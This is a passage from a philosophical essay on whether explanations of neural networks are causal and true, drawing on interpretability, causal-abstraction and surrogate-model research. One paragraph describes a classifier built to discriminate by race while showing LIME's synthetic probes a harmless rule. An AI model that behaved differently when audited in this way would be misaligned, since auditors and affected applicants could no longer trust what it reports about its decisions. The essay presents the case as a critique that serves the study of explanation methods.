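In a running computer, however, each number is a physical state, such as a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip. If something alters the pattern, later patterns that depend on it also change, so the computer passes Salmon's test. Páez grants that the computer is a causal system, but he doubts that anyone could match its circuits to the calculation. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán, who argues that the physical events do not determine the computational result, because each run of a program uses different physical elements.

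The doubt about whether circuits match calculations is hard to accept, because engineers design computers so that they do. One common format stores the number 3 as 32 binary digits, all zeros except the second and the tenth. The program tracks where these digits are stored and can read or overwrite them. Without this match, the computer could not display the right score. Durán's point about different elements is true but proves little, because a pump moves different water each day and still causes the flow.

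What sort of match would be good enough? Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a strict answer. It is not enough that one can translate states of the machine into states of the computation, because an ingenious person could invent such a translation for almost any object. Interventions have to match too:

translation of (the machine's states after an intervention) = the network's states after the translated intervention

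For example, overwriting the right place in memory with the digits for 3 must produce the same result as setting the unit to 3 in the equations. If the results match for every intervention that the translation covers, the machine implements the network. Geiger and his colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, but acknowledge that some philosophers reject this.

Their condition also supports an assumption that other writers make without defending it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2024) treats artificial neurons as parts of a mechanism on the assumption that they are mathematical abstractions of hardware components. Whether this assumption is true can vary between runs. Software sometimes merges several steps of a calculation to save time and never computes a particular unit's value separately. It would then be wrong to say that this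 value caused the output in that run, although it might be right for a run of the same network on another machine.

### Dependence without causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that networks contain no causes, but thinks people can still explain them. A network is software, and Buijsman regards software as abstract. The same program can run on thousands of machines, so it cannot be identical to what happens in any one of them. A machine can also malfunction while the program is correct. Another reason he gives is that researchers want to understand the mathematical function a network approximates, not the physical process that computes it.

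Even so, the output depends on the input and on the network's inner parts, in the sense that if these had been different, the output could have been too. The function the network computes depends in turn on the training data. For instance, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin because most faces in the training data were light-skinned. Developers narrowed the gap by making the data more representative.

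Statements about what would have happened are awkward in pure mathematics, because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a solution from the philosopher Sam Baron and colleagues, who compare impossible situations by how similar they are. With a network, it is usually easier to change the input and run the program.

The philosopher James Woodward set four conditions that an intervention *I* on a variable *X* must meet to be a fair test of whether *X* affects an outcome *Y*. A drug trial in which a coin toss decides who gets the drug is a familiar example. The table applies the same conditions to an engineer setting one unit's output to 3.

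| Woodward's condition | Drug trial | Network |
|---|---|---|
| *I* causes *X* | The toss decides who takes the drug | The engineer's command sets the unit to 3 |
| *I* overrides the other causes of *X* | Patients follow the toss, whatever their doctors would have prescribed | The unit stays at 3, whatever numbers it receives |
| *I* affects *Y* only through *X* | The toss does nothing else to patients' health, so the others get a dummy pill | The command changes the answer only through that unit |
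| *I* is statistically independent of other causes of *Y* | The toss has nothing to do with patients' age or fitness | The choice of 3 has nothing to do with the values of other units |

Buijsman replaces the word "cause" with "depends on" in these conditions and finds that a network can still meet all four. A network meets them more easily than a hospital does, because patients forget their pills and talk to one another.

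This already undermines Páez's conclusion. Even if networks contain no causes, an engineer who says that the answer would have been "fatty" if a certain unit had been at zero may still be saying something true, and she hasn't compared the network to anything. As long as she avoids the word "caused", her explanation meets the factivity condition as well as any explanation in physics does.

Páez himself suggests that a theory like Woodward's would suit networks better than the ones Erasmus and his colleagues chose, because it doesn't require physical processes. They avoided Woodward's theory because he wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they regard as irrelevant to whether something is explainable. So Páez shows at most that networks, considered as mathematics, have no causes of the kind Salmon described.

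Páez has reservations about how researchers in explainable AI use such theories. With one popular method, a rejected loan applicant learns that the bank's system would have accepted her if her income had been higher and everything else the same. Páez objects that incomes do not change in isolation. This is a good objection to using the method as advice, since someone who takes a better-paid job may have to move house or take on new debts. But Páez says his only concern when he discusses causes is what produced the system's decision, and the objection is weak there because an engineer can change one input and leave the rest alone.

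He also complains that the method shows how to change an output without showing why it changes. *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning* similarly argues in its abstract that two accounts based on Woodward's theory, one of them an earlier proposal by Buijsman, fall short when people ask why. The complaint is fair if one can change only the inputs. But someone who can also change the units between input and output can find out which of them the effect passes through, and that is at least part of why the output changes.

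### Which way the dependence runs

Any theory of explanation has to account for the fact that explanation runs in only one direction even where calculation runs in both. Given the sun's angle, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. This asymmetry is harder for Buijsman to account for because he has dropped causes from his account of explanation, and equations hold in both directions.

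A network with only two units is enough to show the problem. Both units in Network A use ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and together they work out the distance between two numbers:

output of A = ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*)

If *x* is 2 and *y* is 1, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1.

Some philosophers explain the direction from inputs to outputs by the fact that inputs determine outputs but not the reverse. In subtraction, the inputs 2 and 1 can only give 1, but an output of 1 could also have come from 5 and 4. Marc Lange objects that this difference disappears given enough detail. When a stone breaks a window, one can say that the window would have survived if nobody had thrown the stone, but also that if the window had survived, nobody would have thrown the stone. The second claim holds because supposing that nobody threw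 the stone departs less from the facts than supposing that the glass was bulletproof.

Buijsman adds that existing programs can calculate the smallest change in the input that would produce a chosen output. For Network A, the pair of inputs nearest to 2 and 1 that gives an output of 3 is 3 and 0, measured by straight-line distance. We can therefore say definitely what the inputs would have been if the output had been 3, yet nobody would say that the output explains the inputs.

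Buijsman's solution appeals to the order of a program's instructions. The computer calculates the units before the output. Raising *x* from 2 to 4 makes the output 3, but overwriting the output with a 3 leaves the inputs at 2 and 1. Buijsman says that one can rely on the direction of causation in the machines that run the program.

The solution works, but it makes it harder to see why he denies that explanations of networks are causal. People often want to explain an event, such as why the hospital's computer labelled a particular mammogram "dense" on Tuesday morning. A mathematical function doesn't do anything at a particular time. Suppose a fault flips one digit in the computer's memory, and the screen shows "fatty" where a correct run would give "dense". The fault, rather than the program alone, explains that label. When nothing goes wrong, the label still results from what happened in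 the machine. We can correctly mention a unit in the explanation if the machine computed that unit's value and used it.

Some explanations of networks seem to be non-causal. Buijsman's example concerns three standards of fairness, which require a system to flag the same share of each group, detect the same share of true cases in each, and clear the same share of non-cases in each. Suppose 20 out of 100 women and 10 out of 100 men carry a disease, and a system detects 80% of carriers and clears 90% of non-carriers in both groups. It flags 24 women (16 carriers and 8 others) and 17 men (8 carriers and 9 others). A network could flag equal shares of both groups while keeping the other two rates equal only if it flagged non-carriers as often as carriers, which would make it useless. This explains why any useful system fails at least one of the standards when the disease is more common in one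 group. The explanation is true, and it uses only arithmetic, without mentioning what happens in any machine.

### Parts that people can change

Many researchers take it for granted that networks contain causes. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to find out which parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a recent overview, describes the aim as finding components that are "causally responsible" for specific behaviours, and the usual test as changing internal signals and seeing what happens. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets this out for a small network with two hidden layers:

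*H*₁ = *f*₁(*X*), *H*₂ = *f*₂(*H*₁), *Y* = *f*₃(*H*₂)

*X* is the input, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the values in the two layers, and *Y* is the output. An intervention replaces part of an equation. For example, setting one neuron in the second layer to zero replaces that neuron's formula with the number 0 and leaves the other formulas unchanged.

Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a complete mathematical description of a large language model would, on its own, be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific situation. Such a model multiplies matrices and predicts the next word whether or not it answers a question correctly.

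They also warn against relying on correlations. If someone throws large block letters into a pond, a person with a good enough instrument might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word. Similarly, researchers may be able to read a fact from the values inside a network even if those values play no part in producing the answer. To find out whether they do, researchers have to change the values and see whether the answer changes.

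The simplest method is ablation, in which researchers disable some neurons and see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is more precise. Researchers give a language model the words "The capital of France is" and save the values of its inner components. Then they give it "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin", and replace one component's value with the saved one. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component was carrying information about the country, which the model uses to answer. Biologists reason similarly when they remove a gene to find out what it does.

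Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex networks as they study organisms. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on a network that classifies images. The team found neurons that responded to curves and traced their connections back through the earlier layers. To rule out that the neurons were responding only to certain curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons responded to these as well. The circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it. Early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the last ones combine those into full curves. Finally, one of the team built a copy by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original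 did.

These causal claims don't seem to be analogies. An analogy needs a second system as its source, and these claims mention only the network. Researchers change what a network does by swapping a value inside it, whereas nobody can reduce the current in a wire by narrowing the water pipe it is compared to.

The parts that matter may be hard to find, however. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that obvious components such as neurons often lack a single clear function. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts with clear functions may be spread over many neurons, and that only research can show how far a given network divides into such parts. The difficulty of finding these parts is a problem for people who want a short and useful explanation, but a neuron with five functions still makes a difference to the output.

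Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call neural networks abstract mathematical objects, not physical ones, yet they require explanations in the field to be causal and to consist of real, physical entities. These statements are compatible only if "network" can mean either the program or a run of it. Páez and Buijsman are right that the program, as a piece of mathematics, contains no causes, but researchers who swap a value and watch the answer change are working on a running program.

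### Two networks with the same answers

One might still suspect that the parts are just a convenient way of talking about a mathematical function. A second small network shows why they are more than that. Network B also calculates the distance between two numbers, but it does so differently:

output of B = 2 × ReLU(*x* − *y*) − (*x* − *y*)

The second network has only one ReLU unit, and a shortcut also carries the inputs straight to the output. (The mammogram classifier has shortcuts too.) If *x* is larger than *y*, the output is 2(*x* − *y*) − (*x* − *y*), or *x* − *y*. If *y* is larger, the unit gives 0 and the output is −(*x* − *y*), or *y* − *x*. The two networks therefore give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

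Both contain a unit that computes ReLU(*x* − *y*), which is 1 when *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. The table shows what happens when an engineer sets the unit to a different value.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Unit set to 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 |
| Unit set to 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

The distance function is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to predict whether the answer will be 3 or 5. To predict that, one has to know which steps the network goes through.

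This counts against Buijsman's suggestion that researchers want to understand only the function that a network approximates. He could reply that A and B are different mathematical objects that compute the same function, and he does accept that outputs depend on inner parts. That position is reasonable, but it means that an explanation of how an output came about has to be right about the steps. Geiger and his colleagues make the same distinction when they say that a function, unlike a program or a circuit, is not yet a model of a computation.

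The example also separates two ways a description can match a network. Fidelity is how closely the outputs match, and faithfulness is how closely the description matches the process that produces them. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness.) The formula for B has perfect fidelity to Network A, but it is false as a description of how A works, because A never doubles anything. Setting the unit to 3 shows the mistake. Someone who says that Network A doubles its first unit can't defend the claim the way a teacher who compares wires to pipes can, by saying that she never meant to imply wires are hollow.

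### Whether anyone can check the weights

Páez also argues that even if causal descriptions of networks can be literally true, nobody could know that one was. He says nobody can verify a network's weights, because there is no direct access to its inner layers, and so nobody can tell whether a proposed explanation meets the factivity condition.

Páez bases this on the statistical concept of identifiability. According to the definition he quotes from a textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, a model is identifiable if a large enough set of training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually are not identifiable. For instance, swapping the two units in Network A, together with their weights, would leave every answer the same. No amount of data about inputs and outputs could show which unit came first, or whether the network was A or B. He concludes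 that nobody can tell which of many equivalent models produced a given output.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because identifiability concerns what one can infer from data, and someone who has the network can read its weights from a file. Many different sets of weights might produce the same behavior, but she can still see that Network A's are 1 and −1 for the first unit, −1 and 1 for the second, and 1 and 1 for the output.

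The mechanists emphasize this access. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers have better prospects with networks than with brains, partly because they know all the learned weights and can perform any experiment they can think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers' observations of networks are exact and their experiments perfectly repeatable.

Páez also remarks that repeating a procedure sometimes gives a different decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between a model and a system helps explain how this can happen even if the weights determine the model's output. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the randomness comes from the system around it, which may then pick a word at random. Páez seems to accept this elsewhere in the same chapter, where he says that a trained model does not behave randomly.

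Páez is more convincing when he says that even someone who could see all the weights might not know what to make of them, but this is a difficulty about understanding. Erasmus and his colleagues would say that a complete list of the weights and steps is a true explanation that nobody can follow, and on that narrow point they seem to be right. The curve circuit suggests that a much shorter description is sometimes available, at least for part of a network.

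His argument about identifiability does apply to people who do not have the weights. Companies often sell access to a network but keep its weights secret, and a patient or loan applicant usually sees only the result. An outsider who tried enough inputs could establish that a network calculates the distance between two numbers, but she could not tell whether setting its first unit to 3 would make the network output 3 or 5.

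## How well simplified causal models match the networks they describe

Someone who cannot see a network's weights can still collect its answers and fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to them. People who have the weights often want a simpler model too, since nobody can follow billions of multiplications. Páez thinks surrogates are the best way to help users understand a network. He does not require them to be strictly true of the network, but people can test how far they are true.

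### Fitting a surrogate

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants by this formula, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × ReLU(debt − 10)

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 35. Debt up to 10 thousand doesn't affect the score, and each additional thousand lowers it by two points. One applicant has an income of 40 thousand and a debt of 5 thousand, so she scores 40. A real network would have many more inputs, and nobody would know a formula this short for it.

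The best-known way to build a surrogate for a single case is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. The program invents many applicants who differ slightly from the real one and gets the network's score for each. It then finds the linear formula that fits these scores best, giving more weight to the applicants most like her. If the invented incomes run from 38 to 42 and the debts from 3 to 7, the result is:

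score = 1 × income + 0 × debt

The formula matches the network perfectly within that range. According to the formula, the applicant's income matters and her debt does not, which is true as long as her debt stays below 10. If she therefore borrowed another 10, her debt would rise to 15, her score would fall to 30, and the bank would turn her down.

A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, can imitate the network for all applicants at once. To build one, a program collects the network's decisions on thousands of applicants. It tries out questions such as "Is the debt more than 10?", keeps the one that best separates the accepted from the rejected, and does the same again within each group. A small tree for this bank might be:

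| Debt | The tree lends if income is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 or less | 35 |
| More than 10 | 45 |

The first row is exactly right, but the second is right only for a debt of 15. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 12 scores 38, so the network accepts her and the tree does not. Adding questions to the tree would make such errors rarer but the tree harder to follow.

### Rudin's objection and two replies

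In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that surrogate explanations must sometimes be wrong. If a surrogate agreed with the network in every case, the bank could use it instead of the network, so a surrogate that is needed alongside the network must sometimes disagree with it. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is among them. Rudin concluded that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to understand without a surrogate.

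Later results cast further doubt on surrogates and similar methods. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) lists several, including proofs that for most kinds of model no practical computation can find explanations that are both short and faithful. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that popular methods for scoring each input's importance can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

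A surrogate can also match a network's answers without reaching them the same way. Rudin gives the example of programs that predict whether someone will be arrested again, which usually rely on age and criminal record, not race. But in American data both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a program fairly well with a rule that mentions only race. The surrogate would have high fidelity, but it would be false to say that the program rated anyone as high-risk because of their race. Even perfect fidelity would not show that a surrogate works the way the network does, since two networks can give the same answers by different steps.

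People can exploit this gap. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race when it processed real people's records. It also detected the slightly unnatural records that LIME generates and applied a harmless rule to those, so LIME's explanations described the harmless rule.

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher answered this kind of criticism by arguing that a surrogate is an idealised model of the network, much as the ideal gas law is an idealised model of a gas. Scientists learn a great deal from models that work differently from their targets, so people can also learn from a surrogate that is wrong in places. This is a good defence of the loan applicant's surrogate, because its zero coefficient for debt is false of the network in general but tells her something true about her own application. It does not defend the surrogate that explains decisions by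 race, because that explanation is itself false, as Ptolemy's explanation by epicycles was.

Some false surrogates are harmless and others are not, so people need a way to tell them apart. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) report that the philosopher Emily Sullivan agrees that falsehood itself is not the problem. In 2024 Sullivan proposed testing whether a method's distortions can form part of a successful idealisation, given what people use the method for, or whether they deceive. Sullivan found that leading methods for ranking inputs by importance currently fail this test, as do leading methods for telling an applicant what change would have reversed the decision.

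The comparison with gases suggests one reason for this. A physicist can calculate the ideal gas law's error at any volume, but the loan applicant isn't told that her formula stops working at a debt of 10. If the bank told her that, the formula would be true enough for her purposes.

### Swapping the insides of two runs

A surrogate imitates only a network's outputs. Researchers with access to the network's internals can hold a simple model to a stricter standard called causal abstraction. The model must also represent the intermediate results that the network computes, and changing those results in the network must have the effects that the model predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with an imaginary network that adds three numbers.

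1. The researcher writes down a simple causal model. Perhaps the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, and then adds the third.
2. She guesses which units in the network hold the subtotal.
3. She tests the guess by activation patching: she swaps the values that those units take when the network runs on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the units do hold the subtotal, the network will add 9 to 3 and answer 12 instead of 6.
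4. She repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the simple model predicted the network's answer correctly.

The resulting percentage is called interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short. If it is 100% for every variable and every possible swap, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on BERT, a language model from 2018. They had trained it to judge the logical relation between two sentences, using difficult sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". BERT was right 88% of the time, compared with 46% for an older type of network. Their simple model was a tree of logical steps that compares the matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results. No part of the tree matched BERT on all 1,000 examples they tested, but most parts matched it on a sizeable subset, within which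 every swap had the predicted effect. These subsets were much smaller for the older network. They could read the relation between two phrases from nearly every place they checked in BERT, but swaps changed the answer as predicted in only a few of those places.

One difficulty is that a network need not keep each intermediate result in its own units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and should answer "true" only if both are true. It has two hidden units:

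first unit = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input

second unit = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input

The network adds the values of the two units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. Its output is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose the researcher guesses that the first unit stores the first input, and tests this with a swap.

| | First unit | Second unit | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
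|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Inputs true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| First row, with the first unit from the second row | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |

Each unit mixes both inputs, so the guess that the first unit stores the first input is wrong. If it were right, the swap would have made both inputs true, and the network would have answered "true". But one can plot the two units' values as a point and turn the axes by 20°. The new coordinates are then exactly the first and second inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and turning the axes back gives values of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network answers "true". The simple model was correct, but the researcher had looked for its variables in the individual units instead of along the turned axes.

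In larger networks a training program searches for the right rotation while leaving the network itself unchanged. Geiger and colleagues tested this on a network that looks at two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. They compared three simple models, all of which give the right answers. These are the swap accuracies for the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, where guessing would score about 50%:

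| What the simple model works out on the way | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 90% |
| What the first object is | 52% |

Without a rotation, the first of these models reached an accuracy of at most 73%. This is good evidence that the network checks each pair before it answers. Fidelity could not have shown this, because all three models have perfect fidelity.

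A simplified model can have perfect swap accuracy and still misdescribe the network. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". A simple model in which BERT computes whether the first word implies the second had a swap accuracy of 100%. But when Geiger and colleagues examined the part of BERT that seemed to store this relation, they could divide it almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was still storing the two words separately at that stage, so the simple model was wrong that it had already computed the relation between them.

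### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation is a very limited kind of map between a simple model and a network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions *any* algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of *any* network that performs the task.

Their most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell every input apart, and that for any answer, each layer has some state that would produce it. A powerful enough map can then recover the input from the layer, carry out the algorithm's steps, and put the layer into a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires, so the swap succeeds because of the map's own computation.

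Sutter and colleagues found that such maps are not hard to train. They used the same task with two pairs of objects but replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network. With rotations, swap accuracy had fallen steeply by the third layer, which seemed to show where the network did its checking. With the more powerful map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in untrained networks with random weights.

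They also tested four sizes of the Pythia language model on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Only the two larger models ever learned to do this. Yet before any training, when the weights were still random, all four had a swap accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that solves the task by noting the order of the names. The algorithm could not explain how the untrained models solved the task, because none of them could solve it.

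Geiger, Harding and Icard tried to rule out contrived translations between a machine and a computation by requiring interventions on the two to match. Sutter and colleagues show that this is not enough without also limiting the translation. Their result casts doubt on simple models that fit a network only through a complicated translation, but not on the claim that a computer runs a given network, because engineers fix the translation from binary digits to numbers in advance and that translation performs none of the network's computation.

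Some signs can reveal a contrived fit. When the researchers trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed because it had memorised its examples. Rotations also gave more sensible results in the largest Pythia model, where they fitted well only once the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as a hint in favour of simple maps, but admit that they cannot justify the preference formally. Some networks seem to store certain information in ways that no rotation would reveal, so insisting on rotations could lead researchers to reject a true description.

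A swap can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. When this happens, the experiment may show how the network *could* produce an answer rather than how it normally does.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could test a huge number of explanations. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

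First, they deleted units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 remaining pieces, or circuits, that could still compute "exclusive or" alone. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's units as logical steps such as "and" and "or", which gave 45,543 readings in all, an average of about 536 per circuit. Second, they started from two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looked for places in the network where swaps came out exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

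It is easy to see how one unit can have several readings. Take a unit that simply adds the two inputs.

| Inputs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading as "or" (yes if above 0.5) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading as "and" (yes if above 1.5) | No | No | No | Yes |

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for an algorithm rose from 8 to about 3,700. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers but did not make any explanation unique. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run a full search on a large language model, so it is not known whether such models have as many competing explanations.

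Méloux and colleagues had the weights and could run any experiment, but they still could not single out one simple explanation. This gives Páez a better argument than the one from identifiability, which fails when researchers can read the weights.

But the result is less damaging to the idea of a true explanation than the numbers make it seem. "Or" and "and" are both accurate but incomplete simplifications of the same undisputed table of values. An explanation becomes false if it adds that the unit does nothing else. The circuits raise a different problem. Each of the 85 could have done the job if the rest of the network had been missing, but that doesn't show which parts did it in the intact network, where the rest may have contributed. To find out, one has to change the parts that an explanation leaves out and see whether the network's answer changes. Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter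 tests of this kind, but doubt that these will always leave just one explanation.

They also consider whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended the rotation method on these grounds against the objection that swaps might work by activating pathways that are normally dormant. This is a fair defence of the method's usefulness, but someone who asks why a network gave an answer wants to know which pathway it used.

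### Anthropic's replacement models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built the most ambitious simplified models of large language models so far. A large language model alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and layers of ordinary neurons, which process that information. The neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a large set of substitute units, called features, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any one word, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or numbers that end in 6.

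The team builds a replacement model by putting the features in place of the neurons. For a given text, they then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the next word. When a small model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", it continued with "DAG". The graph for this text has paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and from those features to "DAG".

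On its own, the replacement model is not a very accurate surrogate for the original. For the small model, its most likely next word matched the original's in only half of the test texts. The test excluded texts where the original was very confident, which would have been easier to match. For each text they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, and they copy the attention patterns from the original. These changes guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original for that text, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

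Ameisen and colleagues check their causal graphs by intervening on the original model. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, add 36 and 59. The graph shows one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and others that estimate the rough size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect from the graph. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly shows that there are separate paths, but it does not fully explain what happens on them.

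The team also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the neuron layers, best versions | About 11.5% for the small model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and its measured effect | 0.72 |
| Similarity between the effects of a change in the corrected replacement and in the original, one layer later (1 = same direction) | About 0.8 |

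The last figure gets worse with each additional layer, and the predicted *size* of an effect can be badly wrong. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for showing which features influence which over a short distance, but much less reliable for long chains of influence.

The simplified models also leave things out. Because the team copies the attention patterns from the original model, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces its answer, "B", mainly to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified that option as correct. The team found features that seem to mark the correct answer only after further investigation. The features can also hide steps that the original model takes.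 For a text about capital cities, a simpler kind of replacement had a path of seven Copenhagen features, which Anthropic's version collapsed into features in the first layer. The collapsed graph also omits an interaction the team saw, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then strengthened each other. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the same thing happens in the original model.

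Anthropic released its software a few months later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since reproduced and extended the work. Others are trying to trace circuits without a replacement model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, introduces a method that traces them in the original model during a single run. It focuses on why attention layers attend to particular positions, which is the largest gap in Anthropic's graphs.

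A replacement model is a second system, like the water pipes a teacher compares to an electric circuit, but it is not an analogy by Frigg's definition because it is a network standing in for another network. Ameisen and colleagues treat every mismatch with the original as a fault and measure it, whereas nobody tries to correct the hollowness of the pipes. Each arrow in an attribution graph is a claim that one thing in the original model affects another. Some of these claims have passed a direct test. An explanation that relies only on those is right about what the output depends on, even though the graph as a whole is not.

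### True of the network, not of the world

Many scientists use networks to study something else, such as a disease, and hope that explaining the network will explain the disease. Oh argued in 2024 that approximate explanations of networks can advance science if researchers test them rigorously. In June 2026 Oh and Jin explained why these explanations are never sufficient by themselves. Even if the network predicts the disease reliably and the explanation is faithful to the network, the network may not reach its answers in the way the disease produces its symptoms.

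The main example is a set of networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained in 2021 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of the regions important to the networks' output highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that distinguish the body's left side from its right. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers revealed which source an image came from. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

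"The network called this scan positive partly because of the marker" is a true causal explanation of the output, but it contains no information about the patient's lungs. In this case tests at other hospitals exposed the problem, but Oh and Jin argue that better predictions would not always help. A misleading feature might occur with the disease in every hospital that anyone can test. Even a network that was right about every possible patient could reach its answers by steps that have no counterpart in the body. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of a network can suggest a hypothesis about the disease, provided the hypothesis also has support from outside the network, such as medical theory or experiments on the disease.

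## How physical metaphors for neural networks fare when tested

Researchers describe neural networks in terms borrowed from physics. They say that a network settles into a state of low energy, that training rolls downhill, or that a network acquires an ability as suddenly as water freezes. Networks are a different type of thing from magnets, balls and water, so these are analogies by Frigg's definition. Each analogy has testable consequences.

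### Energy in a Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full reference from one author's name and the year. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of units that are either on (1) or off (0). In the simplest case, the connection between two units has the same weight in both directions. The units update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up the weights of its connections to the units that are on. It turns on if the total is above zero, turns off if it is below zero, and otherwise stays as it is.

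To show that such a network settles down, Hopfield defined a quantity E:

E = −½ Σ *w*ᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ

Vᵢ is 1 if unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between units *i* and *j*. The sum counts every pair twice, hence the half. For three units this comes to:

E = −(*w*₁₂V₁V₂ + *w*₂₃V₂V₃ + *w*₁₃V₁V₃)

Suppose that *w*₁₂ and *w*₂₃ are 1 and *w*₁₃ is −3, and that units 1 and 3 start on.

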